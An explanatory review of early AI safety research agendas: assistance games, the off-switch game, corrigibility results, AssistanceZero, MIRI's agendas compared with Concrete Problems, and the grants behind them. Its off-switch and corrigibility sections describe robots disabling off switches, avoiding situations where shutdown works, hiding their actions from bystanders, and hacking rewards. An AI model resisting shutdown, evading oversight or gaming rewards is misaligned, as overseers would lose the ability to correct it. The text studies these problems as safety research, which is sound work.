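The person gives up 0.02 points on the demonstration and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. By the same calculation, making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), whereas an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot.

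"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared expert and teaching demonstrations on a simulated grid. A simulated person steered a robot for half of the available time, and the robot then started from a random position and acted alone. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features of the map, whose values only the person knew. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that area was. The teaching demonstration visited both valuable areas, and the robot learned much more about the rewards across the whole map.

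Over 500 random sets of values, teaching did better than expert demonstration on every measure (p < 0.0001). The robot lost less reward from not knowing the goal and estimated the goal more accurately. It learned best when it modelled the person as fairly competent but not perfect. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing, and one that assumes perfection can't distinguish between the many goals that would produce the same path. No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew how the robot learned, so the experiment does not show that ordinary users would teach well.

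### Reducing two players to one

Planning for two players who each have private information is extremely hard in general. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both can see. At each step the coordinator picks the robot's action and gives the person a rule, such as "make one of each if θ is between 0.45 and 0.55".

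The game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see everything that matters. With 100 states of the world and 20 possible goals, the POMDP has 100 × 20 = 2,000 states. The reduction also shows that an optimal strategy can depend only on the current state of the world and the robot's current probabilities for each goal, so the robot does not need to remember everything that has happened.

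The reduced problem can still be very large. A rule has to give the person an action for every goal, so with 5 actions and 20 goals there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible rules at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow the coordinator's plan.

### The off-switch game

In the priorities article's shutdown problem, a robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because being switched off can only reduce its reward. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what changes when the robot's objective is to benefit a person but it is unsure what would benefit them. The robot can act immediately and prevent the person from intervening, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

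Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. Acting immediately yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by not disabling its off switch, even though it has not been instructed to obey the person.

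In general, if U is the action's value to a perfectly rational person, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

Here E is the average value. In the example, Δ is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4, which matches the difference between 6 and 2. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible. The person's choice is valuable because it carries information. If lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time regardless of what the action was worth, waiting would yield only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to act.

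Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The advantage over acting vanishes at e = 0.4. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
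| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers as long as the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler could not judge whether something had gone wrong, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

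In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthened a robot's incentive to wait, but a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified was less useful to its owner. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, so they expected this kind of oversight to become harder to preserve as decisions became more complex. They used one simple model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

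### People who make mistakes or know less than the machine

Russell's group accepted that a robot that reasons this way will sometimes overrule its owner, because real people make mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what the person wants can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But the robot performs worse if it is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational they are. They therefore suggested that robots should look for signs that their model of the person is wrong, and should err on the side of obedience.

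The quality of that model is a serious weakness. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications. Designing a robot to expect teaching is also risky. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that takes behaviour at face value does better with a person who is teaching than a robot that expects teaching does with a person who isn't. A designer who doesn't know how users will behave might therefore prefer a robot that doesn't expect teaching, even though the 2016 paper showed that people have a reason to teach.

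The off-switch result also assumes that consulting the person has no downside. In the example above, waiting is worth 4 points more than acting, so a robot would stop asking if each question took more than 4 points' worth of the person's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that small changes to this assumption, or to the assumptions that the person is rational and that the game lasts a single round, can each produce a robot that resists correction.

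A perfectly rational person may still lack information that the robot has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider a robot that offers to run code to delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

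| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code is worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because for them it is worth +2 on average. The average payoff over both is 1. The robot does best if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which yields an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

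When the person knows everything the robot knows, the robot can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues, who worked at Russell's centre, found that giving the person more information, or the robot less, can sometimes make the robot defer less often. This limit is significant because people most need an off switch for very capable machines, which may know much that their operators do not. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts this game to look for a small set of reward functions that would guarantee that a machine accepts correction.

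### Machines that are certain of the wrong thing

MIRI's researchers had warned in 2016 that uncertainty stops protecting people once a machine becomes confident of the wrong goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI funded, gives a worked example of this problem. A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person (either +2 or −50), and a safe action is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

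The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends. But it estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing the person does can change its choice. In the 5% of games where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, it loses 50 points, which lowers its average by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. Even if it earned the maximum of 2 points in every other game, its average would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6. Adding an off switch does not help, because by its own estimates the robot has no reason to obey it.

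Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded instruction to shut down on command. The person can tell it to take the safe action, and shut it down if it takes the risky one. A working robot earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid situations in which the switch works, the faulty one does so and the average becomes negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain.

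This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that an overconfident agent would be hard to correct, and had listed wrong models as a topic for future work. In the Edge essay, Russell suggested starting with very broad assumptions about what people might value and making the machine averse to risk, so that it would consult people at length before doing anything serious.

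Carey doubts that anyone could make the assumptions broad enough. A machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and calculating exactly over all possible worlds and values is not feasible. Real systems would use approximations, which might also contain errors. Carey argues more broadly that an off switch is for when everything else has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, perhaps on one small module that engineers can verify. The sign error is an artificial example, but the argument only requires that designers make some mistake they did not anticipate.

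*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that the off-switch game begins with a machine already trying to maximise a person's utility, and building such a machine is an open problem. The paper proposes a method that is meant to make a system accept changes, whatever its goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays within Russell's framework and treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game.

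### Scaling assistance games to Minecraft

For years, researchers solved only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, and that most people had dismissed the approach for complex tasks. Laidlaw's team, which included Russell and Dragan, built a Minecraft-style game in which an assistant that cannot see the plan helps a person build a house. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten types of block, more than 20,000 possible actions and over 10^400 possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

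Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, failed. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. Their best PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

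AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the scoring of each game, but an assistant must predict both the goal and what the person will do next. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which block belongs at each location and which action the person will take. The search uses these predictions to estimate the results of possible actions. With the same simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

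Training also required a realistic simulated person. Simulated people trained only to maximise reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Imitating recordings of five people over 18 sessions gave better predictions, but the imitators built too slowly. A combination of imitation and search came closest to real people overall, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to compare three kinds of assistant:

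| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Predicts the person's next action, like code autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

They then asked 16 people to build a house alone and with each of three assistants. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When a participant removed one block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often removed the other excess blocks.

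This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that they are better than the usual ways of training AI assistants. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test the full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a system's output supply the reward, because it was difficult to apply to the game. The study measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game for language models, in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it.

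### Exact solutions and a limit in 2026

Two papers from July 2026 use mathematics to address how hard these games are to solve. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly in one step. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The finished shape needs either both new blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top.

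Suppose the person wants the two blocks side by side, but the robot gives this shape a probability of 0.2. The person places a block at the side. This is the only good move for the side-by-side shape but one of two good moves for the other, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doubles the odds, from 1:4 to 1:2. The probability rises only to 1/3, so the robot still puts its block on top. Placing the first block on top would only strengthen the robot's mistaken belief, so the person cannot prevent the wrong result, even with a simple robot that is trying to help.

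A robot that expects teaching can avoid this. Someone who wanted the other shape could start with the top block without extra effort, so starting with a side block can clearly signal the side-by-side shape. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player. In reply to the earlier worry about robots that expect teaching, Lazarski and Fisac argue that this expectation gives people more control over a robot even when its model of them is inaccurate. But their method requires a separate signal for every goal, which the person must be able to give without extra effort, and they demonstrated it only on this block-building task.

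*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, studies a game that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the person sees a goal and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. With 10 goals and 5 actions for each player, there are 5^10 × 5^5, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies. The paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for such games. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned.

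They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most experts believe to be different, are the same. Particular games may still be much easier, as the block-building example shows. The 63% guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm and the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins. The second condition rules out an assistant whose behaviour changes what the person wants.

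## The four agendas compared problem by problem

All four agendas are about machines that do something other than what people wanted, and many of their problems overlap. They differ more in what would count as a solution and how to start looking for one. MIRI's two agendas have separate columns below because they assume different kinds of machines.

| | Priorities article | MIRI: agent foundations | MIRI: machine learning | Russell's value alignment | *Concrete Problems* |
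|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | AI researchers, economists, lawyers, philosophers | Technical readers, including AI scientists | Machine-learning researchers and other specialists | AI researchers in general | Machine-learning researchers |
| Assumed system | Anything from a self-driving car to a machine that surpasses people | A smarter-than-human machine of any design | A far more capable version of existing learning systems | A machine that serves a person whose goal it cannot see | Modern learning systems, especially agents that learn by reinforcement |
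| Source of danger | Wrong specifications, attackers, loss of control, economic and legal disruption | No theory of reliable reasoning or of how to give a machine goals | An imperfect objective in a very capable system | A fixed objective that the machine never doubts | A wrong objective, too little oversight or faulty learning |
| Form of a result | Proof, policy or study | Definition or theorem | Algorithm with a guarantee | Model of a game, with theorems and simulations | Experiment |
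| First step for a newcomer | Choose a question and propose a project | Formalise an open problem | Extend a known method, or build a game with bugs to exploit | Solve a small assistance game | Train an agent in a room full of vases |

The intended readers of MIRI's agenda and *Concrete Problems* overlapped. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein wrote mainly for a technical audience that included AI scientists. A researcher at Google Brain belonged to both audiences but would have needed different knowledge to contribute to each agenda. When MIRI (2016) answered questions online that October, Jessica Taylor explained that its researchers mostly ask how one could achieve an outcome given some capability, such as unlimited computing power. Typical AI researchers ask how to build a practical system that achieves it. Nobody can experiment with a capability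 that does not exist yet, so MIRI's answers usually had to be definitions or proofs.

MIRI's machine-learning agenda and *Concrete Problems* start from similar technology. One participant in the discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case* describes the agenda's scenario as relatively pessimistic, because there may be little time for research and AI may rest on methods no more principled than modern deep learning. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, see the same methods as an advantage because researchers can experiment on them immediately.

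The first steps for the priorities article and Russell's programme are less explicit than those for the other agendas. In its companion survey, the Future of Life Institute encouraged potential grantees to propose relevant topics not on its list, so a newcomer's first task was to write a proposal. Russell's group had published no list of starter projects, so the first step of solving a small assistance game is inferred from the group's first papers.

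### The vase in each agenda

Only *Concrete Problems* uses the example of the box-carrying robot and the vase, but it also works as a test of the other agendas.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes adding an impact penalty, which requires a definition of change to the environment. The result can be measured, for example as the share of vases still standing in rooms the agent has never seen.

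Russell and colleagues would divide the case among their headings. Suppose an engineer proves that the robot always delivers the box within ten steps if the floor is level. Verification is complete, but the robot still breaks the vase. This is a failure of validity, because the requirement left out the vase, much as their vacuum cleaner's requirement left out the cleanliness of the floor. Control concerns whether someone who sees the robot heading for the vase can stop it, and whether the robot has a reason to prevent this. The article's nearest equivalent to an impact penalty is a brief mention of "domestic" goals that are limited in scope. The article also discusses liability for self-driving cars, which raises the question of who would pay for the vase. These questions are sensible, but an engineer would still not know what to program to protect the vase.

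Taylor and colleagues use the example of a system searching for a cure for Parkinson's disease. It would be acceptable for the system to rent computers to search efficiently through possible remedies, but not to build so many robotic laboratories that they damage the biosphere. Its objective has the same gap as the box-carrying robot's, but this system can do far more harm and is better at getting around a crude penalty. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that responds to an impact penalty by using every available resource to stop bystanders from noticing it. Their worry that a penalty also counts the changes people want applies to the box-carrying robot too. If the box holds a colleague's new computer, the robot could lower its penalty by preventing her from opening it.

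MIRI's mild optimisation doesn't require the designer to define a change. Suppose a careful person carrying boxes breaks the vase on one trip in 200. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times as likely to break it, which means at most one trip in 20. A machine that always takes the highest-scoring route breaks it every time. The designer needs a good model of how people carry boxes, but no list of fragile objects. One breakage in 20 trips may still be too many.

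In Russell's approach, the robot is uncertain about what the vase is worth. Suppose that going straight through earns 0.90 points and going around earns 0.88. The robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the owner would lose 1 point if the vase broke, and a 95% chance that the owner would not care. Going straight through is worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 on average, so the robot goes around. If it can ask the owner at a cost of 0.01 points, it does better still:

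0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.88 − 0.01 = 0.889

The uncertain robot can also learn that the owner hates the vase, whereas a robot with an impact penalty would go on protecting it. But if the designer never allowed for the possibility that vases matter, the uncertain robot will drive into the vase, which an impact penalty would still prevent.

The penalty is the easiest of these ideas to test. It needs only an agent, a grid and some randomly placed vases, while a quantilizer needs a model of trusted behaviour and an assistance game needs a real or simulated person.

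### MIRI's map of the overlaps

MIRI's July 2016 chart compares the topics of its own two agendas and *Concrete Problems*. It lists some matches as different names for the same concept and others as only similarities, some of them "very rough". All the matches with *Concrete Problems* are listed as similarities.

| *Concrete Problems* | MIRI: machine learning | MIRI: agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
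| Negative side effects | Impact measures | Domesticity |
| Reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals | Realistic world-models |
| Scalable oversight | Informed oversight | none |
| Distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification | Ambiguity identification |
| Safe exploration | none | none |

Four of the machine-learning agenda's eight areas have no match in *Concrete Problems*: robust human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimisation and averting instrumental incentives. Decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, from the older agenda, have no match in either 2016 document.

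Some of the matches are much closer than others. Taylor and colleagues say that ambiguity identification and distributional shift share an underlying technical challenge. The two oversight problems are less alike. If a system writes 1,000 novels and its overseer has time to read only ten, the problem is one of scalable oversight, and reading all 1,000 would solve it. Reading them all does not help if the system has plagiarised the novels and the overseer cannot tell, which is a problem of informed oversight. Scalable oversight also includes recognising when the training data do not determine what the reward should be, which Taylor and colleagues treat as ambiguity identification.

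The match for reward hacking is only partial. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the whole problem can be seen as a failure to specify suitable goals about the world. This fits the robot that shuts its eyes better than the robot rewarded for using bleach. Bleach use is already a fact about the world, but the designer chose the wrong fact to reward, so moving the goal from the robot's sensors to the world would not help.

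Other reviewers drew the connections differently. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) groups distributional shift with safe exploration, as mistakes a system might make while learning, and informed oversight with attempts to make a system's decisions understandable. The Future of Life Institute later drew heavily on both MIRI agendas, *Concrete Problems* and its own priorities to make a map of safety research, so the lists were compatible enough to combine, at least for people surveying the field.

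The largest topic that only one agenda covers is the effect of AI on society. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes, only the priorities article is broad enough to include the legal, economic, political and military consequences. More surprisingly, *Concrete Problems* does not include the off switch among its five headings and mentions it only in passing, under side effects. The off switch is one of the few problems to which the priorities article, both MIRI agendas and Russell's programme all give substantial attention.

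According to a common account, given in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems* turned the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. The 2025 paper connects side effects to Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the supervision of superintelligence. This account fits about half of *Concrete Problems*, since it gives no philosophical source for safe exploration or distributional shift, which machine-learning researchers were already studying.

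### What a reader could act on

In the summer of 2016, a machine-learning researcher with standard software could have run the pole-balancing experiment and had a result the next day. But extending "Knows What It Knows" learning to neural networks, one of MIRI's suggestions, would first have required new statistical assumptions, which Taylor and colleagues left as an open question.

The agendas also differ in how easily an outsider could tell whether the work had succeeded. Anyone can see whether an agent has knocked over a vase, an example used in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but MIRI's research was harder to judge. When someone asked in October 2016 how a person with college-level mathematics should evaluate it, MIRI employee Rob Bensinger could suggest only collecting many separate pieces of indirect evidence. The evidence he listed was mixed. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found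 a set of preliminary results leading to logical induction unimpressive, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the finished paper important.

But the texts cannot show that readers acted for this reason. MIRI's machine-learning agenda also contained a practical experiment, the Atari-like game with bugs, and the quantilizer received little attention although it was ready to test. A testable proposal was evidently not enough to attract researchers, though it may have been necessary. Someone who took up side effects in 2017 might have liked the proposed experiment, but might equally have had a grant for safety research or a colleague who had co-written the paper.

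### Hardest problems first, or most practical?

In MIRI's summary, its older agenda and *Concrete Problems* differ in which long-term problems they start with. The older agenda, agent foundations, starts with those that researchers understand least, because these probably need the most work and are the most likely to change how people see the subject. *Concrete Problems* starts with those "most applicable to systems today", because these are the easiest to connect to existing AI research.

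MIRI's reason for starting with the hardest problems is that their answers would be worth more, and its reason for starting with practical ones is that more people could help solve them. Researchers could accept both reasons and still disagree about what to do first. MIRI's summary also overstates how much *Concrete Problems* focused on the long term. Amodei and colleagues claimed only that experiments on modern systems would probably be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

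The main objection to starting with practical problems is that a field can make steady progress on them without approaching the hardest ones. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that almost nobody was focusing on the technical challenges that seemed most central to him. In July 2022, he went through a series of proposals to explain why. Soares considers the central challenge to be the "sharp left turn", the point at which a system's abilities begin to extend to many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. For example, a system trained to make diamonds in many different settings might still pursue something else once it became generally capable. Soares thinks a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful has the same gap, because nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at truth, or at anything else, through such a change.

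Soares supports research on understanding what happens inside AI systems, but thinks researchers have set themselves much easier targets than the problem requires. He warns that their progress "is consistent with never hitting the more ambitious targets". The experiment with vases is open to the same criticism. An agent that passes the test by avoiding obstacles in thousands of random rooms might still do damage once it can act in ways that no room allowed. Yudkowsky had taken a similar position in 2016, when he, Taylor and their colleagues rejected solutions that would predictably fail on highly capable systems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* also cites his argument for a "security mindset", which means guarding against both clear dangers and anything else that is not guaranteed to go right.

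This is a good argument that the hardest problems were neglected, but a weaker one that *Concrete Problems* drew effort away from them. The paper did that only if the people who took up its experiments would otherwise have worked on something harder. Many might have done ordinary machine learning instead, in which case the paper increased the total amount of safety work. Soares also says that he endorses work on other problems, and he acknowledges that his essay argues with imaginary versions of other researchers and probably misrepresents some of their plans.

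The case for working on practical problems is that experiments help show which dangers are real. Amodei and colleagues suggested that inducing reward hacking in experiments might make the topic clearer and more relevant. In a well-known case from the same year, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* recounts, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei found that an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race, because its reward was subtly wrong. Experiments can also expose faults in a remedy, as Krakovna and colleagues' conveyor-belt tests did for impact penalties.

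A negative result is harder to interpret, because the problem may be imaginary or the agent may not be capable enough yet. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that some forms of reward hacking may not occur in relatively simple systems. Experiments are therefore good evidence about side effects and reward hacking, which weak agents already display, but weak evidence about a failure that appears only after a sudden gain in ability. Much of the dispute is about whether the worst problems will appear early in a milder form, and Soares expects that at least one will not.

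The best choice also depends on who is choosing. In October 2016, answering questions about MIRI, Soares said that universities and companies would not do some important kinds of research by default, and that he would think MIRI less important if he learned that they would. This is a reason for a small nonprofit to work on neglected problems, but not for an engineer at Google to switch from experiments to logic. Soares also disagreed with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, about how hard it would be to align a system without a sound theory of how it reasons. He thought this disagreement was one of the main reasons they worked on different things.

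## Authors, signatories and funders

Christiano disagreed with Soares about how to do safety research while advising Open Philanthropy, which had to decide in 2016 how much money to give Soares's institute. Three of Christiano's co-authors on *Concrete Problems* were also advising Open Philanthropy. These ties are relevant to two of the possible explanations for the paper's success, that its authors worked inside the laboratories and that money decided which research got done. Title pages, lists of signatories and grant reports from 2015 to 2017 provide evidence on both.

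### The six authors and their readers

| Author | Affiliation on the paper | Adviser in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI | Known link to the 2015 letter or grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | yes | Reviewed grant proposals |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | yes | none |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | yes | Signed the letter, ran a workshop with grant money |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | yes | Signed the letter, held a grant |
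| John Schulman | OpenAI | no | none |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | no | none |

Amodei soon moved to OpenAI, where MIRI (2016) listed him that September. Two of the authors were then at OpenAI and two at Google Brain.

Amodei and colleagues thank 29 people by name. Nine gave detailed feedback, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The other 20 contributed discussion and comments. They included Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, and Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba, also co-founders of OpenAI. Senior people at three leading laboratories had read or discussed the work before it came out. Amodei and colleagues also thank the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish.

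The acknowledgements in *Concrete Problems* include people from the neighbouring programmes. Jessica Taylor of MIRI, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Russell's group and Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute all commented on the paper, as did Daniel Dewey, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, the three people who made Open Philanthropy's decisions about MIRI a few months later. Being acknowledged does not necessarily mean they agreed with the paper. Christiano worked on it mostly with support from his Future of Life Institute grant, and did a minority of his work at OpenAI and as a contractor for a research organisation. The acknowledgements are consistent with *Concrete Problems* having benefited from groundwork by the other agendas.

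### What laboratory leaders had already signed

DeepMind's leaders had supported safety research well before 2016. All three of its founders (Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman) had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter by 11 January 2015, according to a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The letter had over 70 signatories by then, including about half a dozen other people at Google.

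The letter accompanying the article by Russell and colleagues has a list of prominent signatories, which later grew to include Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; Geoffrey Hinton; Sutskever, then at Google; and Jen-Hsun Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The list includes five people from MIRI, among them Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein. Steinhardt and Christiano appear as graduate students. At least four of the nine people who gave detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems* had signed the letter: Legg, Norvig, Sutskever and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind.

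Support from laboratory leaders cannot explain why *Concrete Problems* did better than the priorities article, which had that support earlier and more publicly. If such support had been enough, the article's questions should have spread through the laboratories during 2015. The 2016 paper more plausibly did better because laboratory employees wrote it and could start on its problems themselves.

The signatures may still have helped Google employees propose a paper on AI accidents in early 2016, because the company's director of research had publicly called such work important and timely. There is no way to know whether Google Brain would have been as encouraging without the letter.

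One paper suggests that the laboratories did not need *Concrete Problems* to start work on safety. Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents", on how to stop interruptions in a reinforcement learning system's training data from affecting its decisions. *Concrete Problems* already cites it. The Future of Life Institute's 2016 annual report, *Making a Difference*, lists the paper among the results of a grant to Bostrom and credits DeepMind's involvement and the press coverage with helping to bring such concerns into the mainstream. The institute had an interest in saying so, but a DeepMind researcher had at least worked on the off switch with someone from an organisation that machine-learning researchers might have considered philosophical.

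### The grants of 2015

Musk's $10 million paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's first grants programme. The institute initially planned to award about $6 million. It invited roughly the strongest quarter of its 300 or so applicants to submit full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). In July, Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. The institute's annual report puts the total awarded at $7.1 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

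Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains its contribution of another $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's staff had read the applications and concluded that good ones would go unfunded. The institute also had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so it could not bring money forward from later years to fund more one-year projects in the first. The extra money made room for short projects, and Open Philanthropy also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period. It later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before it contributed.

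Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, sat on the review panel a year before *Concrete Problems* appeared with him as first author. In its 2017 update on the programme, Open Philanthropy reports that he argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those received grants. Open Philanthropy thought, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. Christiano, a future co-author of the paper, also received a grant, but Open Philanthropy did not name the proposals Amodei supported, so it is unclear whether Christiano's was among them.

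The programme funded a wide range of work, consistent with the priorities article. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, the largest grant went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre that was to employ philosophers, policy analysts and computer scientists. Other grants funded research on the economic effects of AI and on human control of weapons. Russell, Christiano and the Oxford researcher Owain Evans each led a project on how machines could learn what people value, and Fallenstein led one at MIRI.

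Deep learning was less well represented. Open Philanthropy thought the application process might be part of the reason. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, but had not explained this very well, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Well-funded deep-learning groups may not have thought a small grant was worth a long application. The first large programme of safety grants therefore included relatively little work in the area where AI was advancing fastest. *Concrete Problems* addressed that area a year later.

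### What the grants produced

By the end of 2016, the grant-holders had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The 87 workshops include some that they only attended. The Future of Life Institute says elsewhere in the same report that its grants paid for 15 workshops and five academic courses.

Steinhardt organised one of these workshops, on reliable machine learning "in the wild", at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. It took place the same summer that *Concrete Problems* appeared, and Open Philanthropy thought it had helped the AI safety field grow.

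The programme supported papers from several of the agendas, on game theory, logic and statistics. The institute's list includes "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", funded by Russell's grant, and MIRI's papers on quantilizers and logical induction, funded by Fallenstein's. It also includes a paper by Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford on estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data, an approach to distributional shift that *Concrete Problems* discusses.

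The count of 43 papers does not show how much of this was new safety research. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. It gave no examples, and individual cases are hard to judge from outside. For instance, the institute's list includes a paper on the mathematics of hash functions, which the institute describes as progress towards AI systems whose accuracy people can guarantee. That may be right, but a researcher with no interest in safety could have written the same paper.

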